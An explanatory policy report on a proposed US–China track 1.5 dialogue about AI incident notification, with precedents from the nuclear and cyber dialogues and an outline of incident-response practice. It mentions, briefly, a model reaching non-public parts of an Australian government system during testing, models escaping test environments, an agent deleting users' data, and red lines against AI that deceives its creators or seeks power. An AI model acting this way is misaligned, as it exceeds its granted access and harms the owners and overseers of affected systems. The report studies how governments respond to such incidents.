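# A Track 1.5 Dialogue Between the United States and China on AI Incident Response: Possible Scope and Obstacles

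## What track 1.5 means and where United States–China talks on AI incidents stand

A track 1.5 dialogue is a series of meetings in which government officials, attending in a private capacity, talk with experts from outside government. It is called 1.5 because it falls between official negotiation (track 1) and conversation among private citizens (track 2). AI incidents are a fairly new subject for the format. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour causes or nearly causes serious harm. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold official talks on AI and to set up a communication channel for such incidents. What a track 1.5 dialogue could add depends on how far those talks have got.

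### The three tracks

In track 1 talks, officials speak for their governments. They follow instructions, and the other side may hold them to what they say. American and Chinese officials held a track 1 meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024.

Participants in track 2 talks do not speak for a government. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have run a track 2 dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), and each side had published three reports on the meaning of AI terms.

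Track 1.5 talks bring together government officials and scholars. The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations in Beijing began talks on cybersecurity in 2009 that included both scholars and serving officials. An official in such a meeting can try out an idea, or explain how an agency works, without committing anyone to it. But because the meeting cannot make binding commitments, participants have to take whatever they work out back to their governments, which may ignore it.

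The labels are looser in practice than this suggests. Most Chinese universities and think tanks are state institutions, so a Chinese expert who attends as a private citizen often has closer ties to government than an American counterpart does.

### Incidents, and what people do about them

An incident can occur without an attacker or even any damage. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) gives an example from June 2026. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, a model from OpenAI, an American company, entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics without anyone intending it. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

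Incident response means detecting an incident, assessing how serious it is, stopping it, restoring normal operation and learning from it. In a case like the Australian one, responders would cut off the model's access, check the logs to see what it had touched, tell the system's owner and change the test to prevent a repeat.

People easily confuse incident response with information sharing and incident reporting. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, compares the three in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held on 14 May 2026.

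| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Two or more ways | One way, usually from company to authority | Two or more ways |
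| Main actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

The Forum also warned against mixing them up. A scheme for sharing information should not accidentally trigger reporting duties (companies would presumably share less if it did). Reporting deadlines should leave time for proper analysis. A law that requires companies to report does not give anyone the capacity to respond.

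A warning from Washington to Beijing about an AI incident is usually called a notification, and the two governments have been discussing notification since September. It doesn't fit neatly into any of the three columns. Like a report, it goes one way, but no higher authority can demand it or punish the sender for delay. It is also most useful while the incident is still under way, when the sender knows least about it.

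### From Woodside to Beijing, 2023 to 2026

President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 that their governments would talk about the risks of advanced AI. Officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House and the State Department sent the American delegation, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese one. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese side objected to American technology restrictions. They issued no joint statement and set no date for a second meeting. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

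*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, credits the Geneva meeting with producing the Lima statement. This may overstate the meeting's role, since the statement came from a leaders' summit six months later. The article also describes the following two years as a freeze, with no formal discussion of AI risks. The freeze began to lift when President Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue between their governments. He gave no agenda.

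The American side had a narrower purpose in mind than the Chinese side seemed to. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken of a "race to the top" on safety, which could cover much more. On 12 May, according to the same newsletter article, Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that runs the track 2 dialogue with Brookings, called a sweeping cooperation framework unrealistic. Xiao recommended several narrow steps instead, including exercises based on imagined AI accidents and a means of communicating about AI incidents. Four months later, the governments agreed to a means of communicating about incidents. No public evidence shows that they took the idea from Xiao, but non-officials were discussing it before it appeared in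 an official text.

Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks of the summit. In July, Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that they would take place in September, with Bessent leading the American delegation.

### The September 2026 agreement

The talks took place in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. On Sunday 20 September, after meeting Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports his reasoning that the two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency", as with any cross-border activity. Chinese state media mentioned only a discussion of issues relating to AI.

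Four days later, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI, as part of their existing economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). "First" evidently excludes the Geneva meeting under Biden. Diplomats and national security officials handled the subject in 2024, but by 2026 it had passed to tariff negotiators.

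Trump and Xi discussed AI on 24 September. According to *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Xi said the two countries compete in AI but have more reason to cooperate, and should not put up defences against each other. He also wanted them to prevent misuse together and keep the technology under human control. Trump agreed that they should keep talking.

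Each government then published its own list of results. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) came out late on Friday 25 September, Washington time. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) followed on Saturday and lists AI seventh of eight items. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints the two AI passages, which are three sentences each and match closely. Both governments announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", a further exchange and a bilateral communication channel for incidents.

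The differences are small, though one or two could matter. The White House refers to the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while Xinhua refers to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, so it should not limit the channel to future, more powerful systems, but a reader unfamiliar with the term could easily think it does. The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese list does not include this. Asked about it on 26 September, China's foreign ministry politely avoided adopting the term, replying that China "respects the U.S. formulation" (ChinaTechNews, *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

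The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government promised it "in November 2026". The American wording would allow a meeting in October, and Sputnik's Chinese summary renders that wording as "before November".

The two governments also disagree about global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, supported the dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Two days after the Chinese list appeared, Guo Jiakun said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI worldwide, and that China was also willing to keep in touch with the United States through the bilateral dialogue (Wu and Feng, 2026, *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通*). A channel for incidents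 can probably survive this disagreement, because neither government has to accept general rules to send a warning. The disagreement would affect talks on shared safety standards sooner.

The United States and China have also agreed that their armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, "as soon as possible" in the Chinese wording. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) treats this memorandum as separate from the AI channel. Neither government has explained which channel an officer should use if an AI system causes an incident in a military setting.

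### November 2026

Bessent returned to the subject in a speech on 10 November. According to an EconoTimes report a week later, he said the two countries were setting up a direct way for either government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. He expected the November talks to also cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over consequential decisions. China's public summary of the agreement mentions neither. Bessent presented the dialogue as a way to manage shared risks and misunderstandings, and acknowledged that the two countries' interests might diverge.

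This account is second-hand, so its exact wording should not carry much weight. But if "its models" is accurate, each government would warn about systems from its own country. That makes sense because the developer's government is likely to hear about an incident first. It leaves a gap when a company in one country publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and someone elsewhere modifies and misuses the model, because neither government may consider the modified version its own.

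Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting amid new friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips. According to a headline the same day in Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xi had made the same point in September, and the headline gives no new information about the channel.

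It is unclear whether the promised AI exchange took place in November. On 17 November, EconoTimes noted that the governments had announced no date for it. On 24 November the commentator Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as set for that month and did not mention any meeting or result. By contrast, the Board of Trade, which the two leaders launched on the same September visit, met by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry announced the meeting within a week. The AI exchange may have been delayed. It may also have taken place without an announcement, since the September session was held inside trade talks and the commerce ministry described it as a dialogue only afterwards. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami, and could announce something there.

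### What the governments have left open

Neither government has said publicly who will receive the other's warnings about AI incidents. Bessent and He Lifeng led the talks, but a finance ministry or a trade negotiator's office is an odd place to send a technical warning about a model that has escaped its test environment. In the American government, the main technical contact for the leading AI companies is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In China, the leading AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration. A warning might have to pass through several offices before it reached anyone able to judge it. People who have worked in these bodies could at least map the route on each side and identify where a message would stall.

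The threshold is just as vague. Bessent's proposal of 20 September covered incidents that could affect national security. The text of 25 and 26 September refers to incidents without qualification. By November the threshold was a "serious" incident, at least in EconoTimes' paraphrase. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which events would qualify or what kind of notice each side would give. In the Australian case, a model got into a government system abroad, apparently without harming anyone, and China had no part in it. An American official might reasonably see no reason to tell Beijing, but a Chinese official might want to know, because a leading American model that had done this could do it again elsewhere. Experts and officials could work through a few dozen such cases, real and invented, to see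 where the two sides' thresholds differ. Official negotiators would find that harder, since each answer might sound like a commitment.

The two countries would also need to agree on what to do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as summarised by EconoTimes, that they have no common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack. An alert without agreed next steps might make this worse. Suppose Beijing receives a message that an American model is behaving unexpectedly on foreign networks, and the sender then goes silent for a day while engineers investigate. Chinese officials would have to decide whether to disconnect systems, ask questions, or treat the message as cover for an operation. A track 1.5 group could draft the routine parts of a procedure for that day: how soon to acknowledge a message,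 which questions the receiver may ask, when the sender owes an update, and how either side declares the incident over.

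## How a semi-official dialogue works and what earlier ones achieved

American and Chinese think tanks have organised unofficial and semi-official security talks for more than twenty years. The best-documented series was a track 1.5 dialogue on nuclear weapons, in which officials, military officers and scholars from the two countries met about twice a year from 2004 to 2019, usually in Beijing or Hawaii. Two regular participants, Santoro and Gromoll (2020), in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*, judged that both sides had gained from it. Their verdict calls for some caution, since Santoro helped to organise the meetings and the Pentagon agency that funded them also sponsored the review. But they are frank about what went wrong, and an AI dialogue would probably work in much the same way.

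### From the first invitation to the last briefing

Think tanks, rather than governments, usually convene track 1.5 dialogues. One think tank in each country sends invitations, and the two agree on the agenda. For most of the nuclear series, the American convener was the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, working with the Naval Postgraduate School. It had two Chinese partners, one with ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and the other to the foreign ministry. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid nearly all the costs.

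The alternative to government funding is private money. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have paid for the track 2 talks on AI between Brookings and Tsinghua. Harvard itself funded a track 2 group on cybersecurity, according to Voo's *Belfer Center Convenes U.S.-China Cyber Security Working Group*. Government funding shows that officials are interested, but it can stop when they lose interest. Santoro (2022) recounts in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* that the Chinese side sent noticeably more junior people to the nuclear talks from 2018, and that much of the funding then ended.

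Each side picks its own delegation, so neither can make the other send the people it most wants to meet. Officers from the PLA's nuclear missile force did not attend the first few rounds. From the late 2000s they sat along the back wall and rarely spoke. Later they joined the table and presented papers, but none came in May 2019. The offices that would send or receive an AI warning might be just as slow to send people. The size of the meeting also matters. About 80 people attended the February 2015 round, according to Pacific Forum's *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations*, and Santoro and Gromoll found that the Chinese participants spoke more freely in small groups and tabletop exercises than in full sessions.

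Attending in a "private capacity" is partly a fiction, because officials still answer to their ministries. At the start of each nuclear round, the organisers announced that participants were speaking privately and should not be quoted by name. American officials repeated the disclaimer before presenting their papers. Nobody took this as permission to say whatever they liked. But in talks on AI incidents, the same disclaimer would let an official say "we would probably want to hear within a day" without offering a 24-hour rule.

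A semi-official dialogue fails when officials are too cautious to speak freely in it. Wheeler (2014), in *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China*, a study for a research centre that advises the Pentagon, reports that Chinese participants held coordination sessions before meetings and that superiors reviewed their prepared remarks. In the early rounds of the nuclear dialogue, they read out stock positions. It took three to five years before they would say which questions Beijing was still debating.

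Most such meetings follow the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not say who said it. Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists, applied a version of the rule at an arms control meeting in Shanghai and did not seek consensus, which left participants free to disagree (Pugwash, 2019). The rule protects participants from journalists more than from governments. A former senior US official who took part in a separate track 2 dialogue on military AI assumed that someone at every meeting was assigned to collect information on the Americans. The official, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, didn't mind, because an intelligence report would get the American message to Beijing faster.

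Participants do much of the useful work in writing before they meet. In the early Brookings–Tsinghua rounds, each team sent the other memos explaining how it understood a topic. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought the most valuable memos were those on how AI systems fail. A side that believes the other is unaware of the dangers and will deploy unsafe systems has a reason to cut corners itself. The memos showed that both teams knew about the failures. Writing also exposes misunderstandings that interpreters can miss. Jack Shanahan, a retired US general, told DefenseScoop that he and his Chinese counterparts talked past each other about autonomous weapons until both put their definitions in print. Defining terms takes time, though. Participants in the nuclear series spent four or five years on basic terms such as "deterrence", which the Chinese side heard as close to blackmail.

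Finally, somebody has to take the results to people with authority. The organisers of the nuclear talks consulted the State and Defense departments beforehand about timing, substance and messages, and briefed them afterwards. Shanahan's group met Pentagon officials before a session in Thailand in May 2024 and planned to see them again afterwards. Other debriefings are much less formal. The former official described debriefing old colleagues "over a beer".

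Most of the value is probably lost at this last step. Wheeler reported that no office inside or outside the US government regularly tracked such talks, and that American participants complained that even modest ideas rarely led to government action. In the nuclear series, one Chinese expert said that Beijing "was not listening to us". Santoro also blames the discussions themselves, in which participants spent most of their time explaining national positions and little time narrowing their differences. He recommends firmer chairing and joint studies by Chinese and American experts. A group working on AI incidents could go further and agree, before its first meeting, which office on each side will read its drafts.

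### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The longest-running unofficial talks on AI between the two countries began in October 2019, after Brookings proposed them to a former Chinese vice foreign minister at a Tsinghua University conference that July. The participants are experts and former officials. Members of both teams described their work in a public Brookings discussion, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). By then Colin Kahl, an undersecretary of defence under Biden, was leading the American team. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua said the Chinese side draws on a pool of nearly 30 experts, who also meet among themselves. The teams have met in third countries, and online during the pandemic. They published nothing about the talks for the first few years, and Meserole thought this helped build trust.

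Their best-known product is a glossary. At the ninth round, in Munich on 18 February 2024, they discussed the first six terms, which included "autonomous weapons systems", "lethality" and "human-machine interaction". They compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published, rather than trying to write shared ones, and released the results that August. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher in the terminology group, said that the group learned where the two sides saw different risks by discussing phrases such as "meaningful human control". The same method would suit the word "incident", because officials could compare definitions without giving up their own.

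The teams also worked through hypothetical crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, began with short cases, such as a conventional weapon that uses AI and goes off by accident. Later ones involved disinformation, or AI and nuclear weapons together. She wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same side. The teams also took turns writing the scenarios, and the differences showed what each team feared most.

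Role-play in the other track 2 dialogue, the one Shanahan joined, came closer to incident response. In one exercise, a faulty algorithm caused an invented country's weapon to hit another country's aircraft and kill the pilot. The players concluded that nobody would believe this explanation unless the weapon's owner had already done extensive work on safety standards and openness. The group then began drafting standards for accident investigations. Because neither country would let the other's investigators in, the draft had to address the harder problem of how one side could trust that the other had found and fixed the cause before returning the system to use. The American participants hoped to finalise the standards in Thailand.

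The Brookings–Tsinghua talks have concentrated on national security, especially military AI. A commercial model that escapes from a test raises different questions, because a company holds the evidence and the military is not involved. By 2026, Chinese and American experts in unofficial talks were also discussing loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology, according to Xiao's essay in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Progress has been uneven. Xiao said in 2025 that new sanctions made the conversations harder. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, said that some rounds made no progress and others brought sudden advances.

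### Scientists' statements on AI safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. The Shanghai participants included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. The scientists have issued a public statement after each of these meetings, whereas the Brookings–Tsinghua teams began in private.

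In Beijing the scientists proposed red lines, including a ban on developing AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power or deceive its creators. Their Venice statement of September 2024, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), is more relevant to incidents because it called for states to prepare for emergencies. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* quotes a passage asking experts and safety authorities to set up incident reporting and contingency plans. The scientists endorsed emergency preparation in general terms two years before the governments agreed on a channel. Their statement gives the idea scientific authority, but officials would still have to decide who telephones whom and in what language.

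### The cyber dialogue

The closest precedent for a dialogue that includes serving officials is the cybersecurity series between the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR). The series included two joint exercises in 2011, one in Beijing in June and one in Washington in December. *US and China engage in cyber war games* (2012), a Guardian investigation carried in Mail & Guardian, reports that State Department and Pentagon officials took part alongside Chinese counterparts. In one exercise, each side described what it would do if attacked by a sophisticated virus like Stuxnet, which had damaged Iranian nuclear equipment. In the other, each team explained how it would react to an attack by the other side, according to Army Technology's summary of the report.

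James Lewis of CSIS, who arranged the meetings, told The Guardian (2012) that officials on both sides "start out as observers and become participants". The press called the exercises war games, but a participant in later rounds objected to the term in *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue* (2017), a post for the Council on Foreign Relations. The two sides discussed how they might respond to certain attacks and what cooperation and communication they would expect from other states.

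The same post describes an official arrangement that resembles a modest version of the planned AI channel. American and Chinese officials took almost nine months to set up an email address for cyber incidents, and some observers mocked them when they announced it in June 2016. At the tenth CSIS–CICIR round, in January 2017, Chinese participants said the address had since handled more than 2,000 incidents, mostly networks of hijacked computers, counterfeit websites and flaws in sites. The figure comes only from the Chinese side, and the incidents were routine. Still, a channel in regular use is more likely to work in an emergency than an untested one.

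The hardest subjects remained difficult to discuss even with officials present. *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations* (Segal 2017), a participant's account, describes a November 2017 round in which the Chinese side would not discuss military cyber operations. When the Americans asked whether articles in Chinese military journals reflected official thinking, the Chinese side answered that researchers should keep to official documents, which gave no guidance on the matter. The Americans also used the meeting to warn mildly that China was slipping on its 2015 promise not to hack companies for commercial gain, but Segal heard no reply.

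### Did unofficial talks change official policy?

Participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue point to the presidents' Lima statement of November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons. Kahl told the Brookings audience that the two teams had already agreed on this aim and were proud to see the presidents endorse it. The dates fit his account, since Brookings listed the principle among the teams' shared understandings shortly before the official talks of May 2024, six months before the presidents' statement. The teams' view could also plausibly have reached government, because former senior officials like Kahl can contact their successors.

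That is better evidence that the dialogue had a chance to influence the two governments than that it did so. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" on nuclear use, so Washington did not need the dialogue for the idea. Beijing's decision to join the United States in saying so still needs explaining, and no public government record traces that decision to the track 2 talks. Andrew Forrest, the Minderoo Foundation's founder, gave the glossary much of the credit, which seems too generous for a document that compared existing definitions.

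An anonymous participant told DefenseScoop that AI probably wouldn't have been among the results of the November 2023 summit without track 2 talks, because officials had to grow comfortable with such a complicated subject before recommending it to their leaders. This may be partly true, but both governments had just attended the first international AI Safety Summit in Britain, and by then AI would have been hard to leave off the agenda.

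The main American purpose of the nuclear series was to bring about official talks, and it failed to do so in fifteen years. After a friendly summit in 2013, many Chinese participants said they would recommend official talks, but Beijing still refused. Santoro concludes that the question of whether such dialogues moved governments is "most certainly unanswerable". Wheeler called the gain in American understanding of China's nuclear intentions "modest and slow". Experts can probably supply wording and preparation once leaders want an agreement, but do little to make them want one. The leaders have already said that they want a channel for AI incidents, which gives a track 1.5 group a better chance than the nuclear experts had.

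### Whether to add track 1.5 now

Hass thinks the official AI meeting in Geneva in 2024 was "shambolic" because it was poorly prepared, with the two delegations arriving with different expectations about the agenda and the outcome. Experts and officials meeting privately beforehand could have discovered this without much trouble. Such meetings also have more time for detail. R. David Edelman, a former US official in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, said in the same podcast that people in government have no time for "100-hour dialogues" and long studies. He added that unofficial talks leave governments "total deniability" if an idea goes wrong.

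Neither advantage strictly requires officials to take part. The argument for track 1.5 over track 2 rests on what Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls an "expertise-authority gap": companies, universities and safety researchers understand the most advanced systems, while governments would have to manage a national crisis. For example, engineers drafting a form for reporting a runaway model might not know that the night-duty officer who receives it cannot open attachments, but someone from that office would tell them.

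Governments may also value a dialogue for what they learn about the other side. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), former American officials argue that talks on AI safety give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. Santoro and Gromoll had made a similar case for the nuclear series. They argued that the Americans shared more than the Chinese did, but most of what the Americans shared was already public, while the little they learned in return was rare. The benefit is less clear for AI, since Chinese companies publish many of their models.

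Supporters also expect unofficial talks to continue when official ones stop, as the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue did between 2024 and 2026. But the nuclear dialogue, which included officials, did not last. It rarely missed a meeting until 2018, when the Chinese side failed to host that year's Beijing round. The Chinese side failed to host again in 2019, and the Americans suspended the series. Academics from the two countries still met in Beijing that autumn. Including officials makes a dialogue more useful but also easier to stop, because they need permission to attend. It would be sensible for the non-officials to have their own funding and a standing agreement to meet without the officials if necessary.

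Critics doubt that the Chinese participants can speak for themselves. Few Chinese AI experts now dare to say anything that conflicts with national policy, according to Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*. Wheeler found that every Chinese body in the nuclear talks had some affiliation with the country's national security organisations, and noted reports that CICIR, the partner in the cyber dialogue, belongs to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. (The Guardian reported that American intelligence officials used the cyber meetings for contact with the other side as well.)

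Chinese participants' ties to the state are partly an advantage in designing an incident channel. A scholar with no access to officials could not say what Beijing would accept, or take a draft to anyone with influence. Chinese participants also do not always agree with one another. They argued among themselves at the nuclear meetings from the late 2000s, and in the 2025 Brookings discussion Xiao pointed out that Chinese scientists were divided over how soon human-level AI might arrive. But that was a fairly safe subject for disagreement, and on military hacking the Chinese side presented a united position. Americans could therefore mostly trust a Chinese expert's advice on procedure, but would need to check the same expert's account of a real incident.

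A semi-official dialogue can also give a government an excuse to neglect official talks. After years of American requests for official nuclear talks, Chinese participants began to say that these were unnecessary because the track 1.5 dialogue was working well. Washington tried to get official talks by offering a detailed briefing on its 2010 nuclear review only in an official meeting, but Beijing declined the briefing. Something similar could happen with AI if officials exchanged only pleasantries and left the difficult questions to the experts. The other government might also mistake an official's private suggestion for an offer.

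Santoro argues that unofficial talks should act as "support platforms" once official ones exist. For AI incidents, the official negotiators could set the questions and a deadline, and the Track 1.5 group would send both governments the same written report, so that neither had to rely on its own delegates' memory of what each side offered. The group would also need a narrow job, because other US and Chinese experts already meet to discuss AI. NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) describes an informal network of them meeting at think tanks and universities. A general China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue, set up in 2023, held its third meeting in Beijing on 25 August 2026, with Chinese government departments and the Asia Society among those present. According to Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing focuses on political trust* (2026), the agenda covered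 AI, political trust, trade, and science and technology, which probably left little time for incident procedures.

The remaining objection is that the participants' agreements will not bind anyone, and the nuclear talks show how quickly an understanding can fade. Senior Americans in the earlier dialogue had acknowledged that their country was vulnerable to Chinese retaliation, whatever a president could say in public. But at a track 2 meeting in Shanghai in March 2024, a well-known American scholar said the United States could tolerate retaliation by a few Chinese warheads, though not by dozens or hundreds. The CICIR researcher Liu Chong came away thinking that earlier points of consensus were weakening (Thomas, *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*). Official promises can lapse too. In 2006 the two countries' presidents committed to a nuclear dialogue that never took place.

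The objection is stronger against principles than against procedures. An office can start using a contact list or a form for the first message without anyone ratifying it, and find out within a few weeks whether it works. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) doubted that a hotline for AI incidents would be much use, given how earlier crisis lines between the two countries had performed, and expected more from unofficial talks that simulate conflicts. Experts could combine the two by running an invented incident through the hotline with the duty officers who would handle a real one. Each government could then decide for itself what to change.

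## Incident response practices the two countries could compare

Before duty officers from the two countries rehearse an AI incident together, each side needs to know how the other would handle one alone. Much of this information is public. China has published a national emergency plan, a response guide for AI companies and reporting deadlines. The American arrangements are spread across federal agencies and states and are partly classified. But both countries have taken the basic stages of response from cybersecurity, so a track 1.5 group would start with a common outline.

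### From the first alarm to the final review

The usual stages of incident response still apply to AI, but each is harder to carry out. It therefore doesn't seem quite right either to treat AI as ordinary IT or to call for a brand-new approach. Most advice on AI incidents does one or the other, according to Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity, in an abstract that NIST (2026) published for its May workshop.

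Incident response starts with detection. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor users' requests and the model's outputs. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI has caught scams, influence operations and malware campaigns this way. Detection is more difficult with AI agents, which are models that take actions such as running code or sending email. Security tools mostly look for intruders, but an agent can do damage with permissions that its owner gave it. In early 2026 China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, warned that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, could misunderstand an instruction and delete a user's emails or core production data. Such a deletion might look like routine cleanup to someone monitoring the system.

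Responders then judge how serious the incident is. With ordinary software, they can count the machines affected or the records stolen. Microsoft points out that the same kind of AI error can be much more serious in one use than another, as a wrong answer about medicine is worse than one about trivia. So responders need to know who is using the model and for what, which the developer often can't see.

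Containment means stopping the harm from spreading, if necessary before anyone understands it. A developer can restrict access to a model, switch off one feature or withdraw the model. In February 2024, for example, Google paused only Gemini's ability to generate images of people. An agent's owner can also revoke the passwords and digital keys that give the agent access to other systems.

These measures are much weaker once a developer has published a model's weights. The developer can take down its own copy, but people who have downloaded the model can still run, modify and share it. Responders then have to act on the systems around the model. Cloud companies can cut off the machines it runs on, and the owners of systems under attack can fix the flaws it exploits.

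Containment may also have to last for weeks. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with American intelligence agencies, warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take that long. It recommends writing a short-term containment plan for every AI system before deployment, so that staff know what to do with the system during the investigation.

Recovery is less certain for AI systems than for ordinary software, where engineers can often find a bug, correct it and run a test to confirm the fix. A model may respond differently to the same prompt the second time, and its behaviour can have several causes, such as its training, its instructions and the tools connected to it. If engineers can't reproduce a failure, they can't be sure they have fixed it, so they may have to bring the system back with fewer permissions, or return to an earlier version, and watch it closely.

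The last stage is review. Many technology companies hold "blameless postmortems", in which staff investigate what went wrong without looking for someone to punish. The people closest to an incident are more likely to be honest if they don't fear for their jobs.

### The Chinese system

China's leaders issued a new National Emergency Response Plan in February 2025, covering emergencies from floods to terrorism. The full text, which Zhengzhou Daily (2025) printed, lists AI security among the subjects that officials should monitor for early signs of trouble, but not among the plan's types of emergency. Zhang and colleagues, and Karson and Koh in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, describe the plan as placing AI security incidents beside earthquakes and infectious diseases, which is true only of the monitoring list.

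That second list classes cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents as kinds of accident. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), under its Communist Party name, coordinates the response to them. An AI incident that involved networks or data would therefore probably reach the CAC. If an AI system caused an explosion at a chemical plant, the emergency management ministry would be more likely to take charge.

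The plan sorts most emergencies into four grades, but officials must immediately report anything that could grow into one of the top two. They should also quickly step up the response to improbable but very dangerous events. Both instructions would suit AI incidents, whose first signs are often ambiguous.

TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, adopted an incident response guide for generative AI services on 15 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The guide does not have the force of law. Zhang and colleagues count ten categories of incident, which TC260 took from an existing national standard. Two summaries of the guide, LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) and AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the social enterprise Concordia AI, focus on three: harmful or illegal content, data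 security incidents such as leaks and poisoned training data, and cyberattacks such as tampering with a model.

Companies grade incidents on a four-level scale, with Level 1 the worst, by the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. The newsletter's example of a Level 1 incident is large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security, and its example of Level 2 is a mass leak of sensitive personal data.

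The guide's steps fall into four phases. To prepare, a company sets up a response team, decides when staff should escalate a problem, and holds training and drills. It then monitors the model's inputs, outputs and parameters, with automatic alerts. When something goes wrong, the team grades the incident, activates the matching plan, contains the problem by suspending the service or retraining the model, and tests the service before resuming it. The team should immediately report any incident at Level 3 or worse. Afterwards, it audits its response and updates its manuals.

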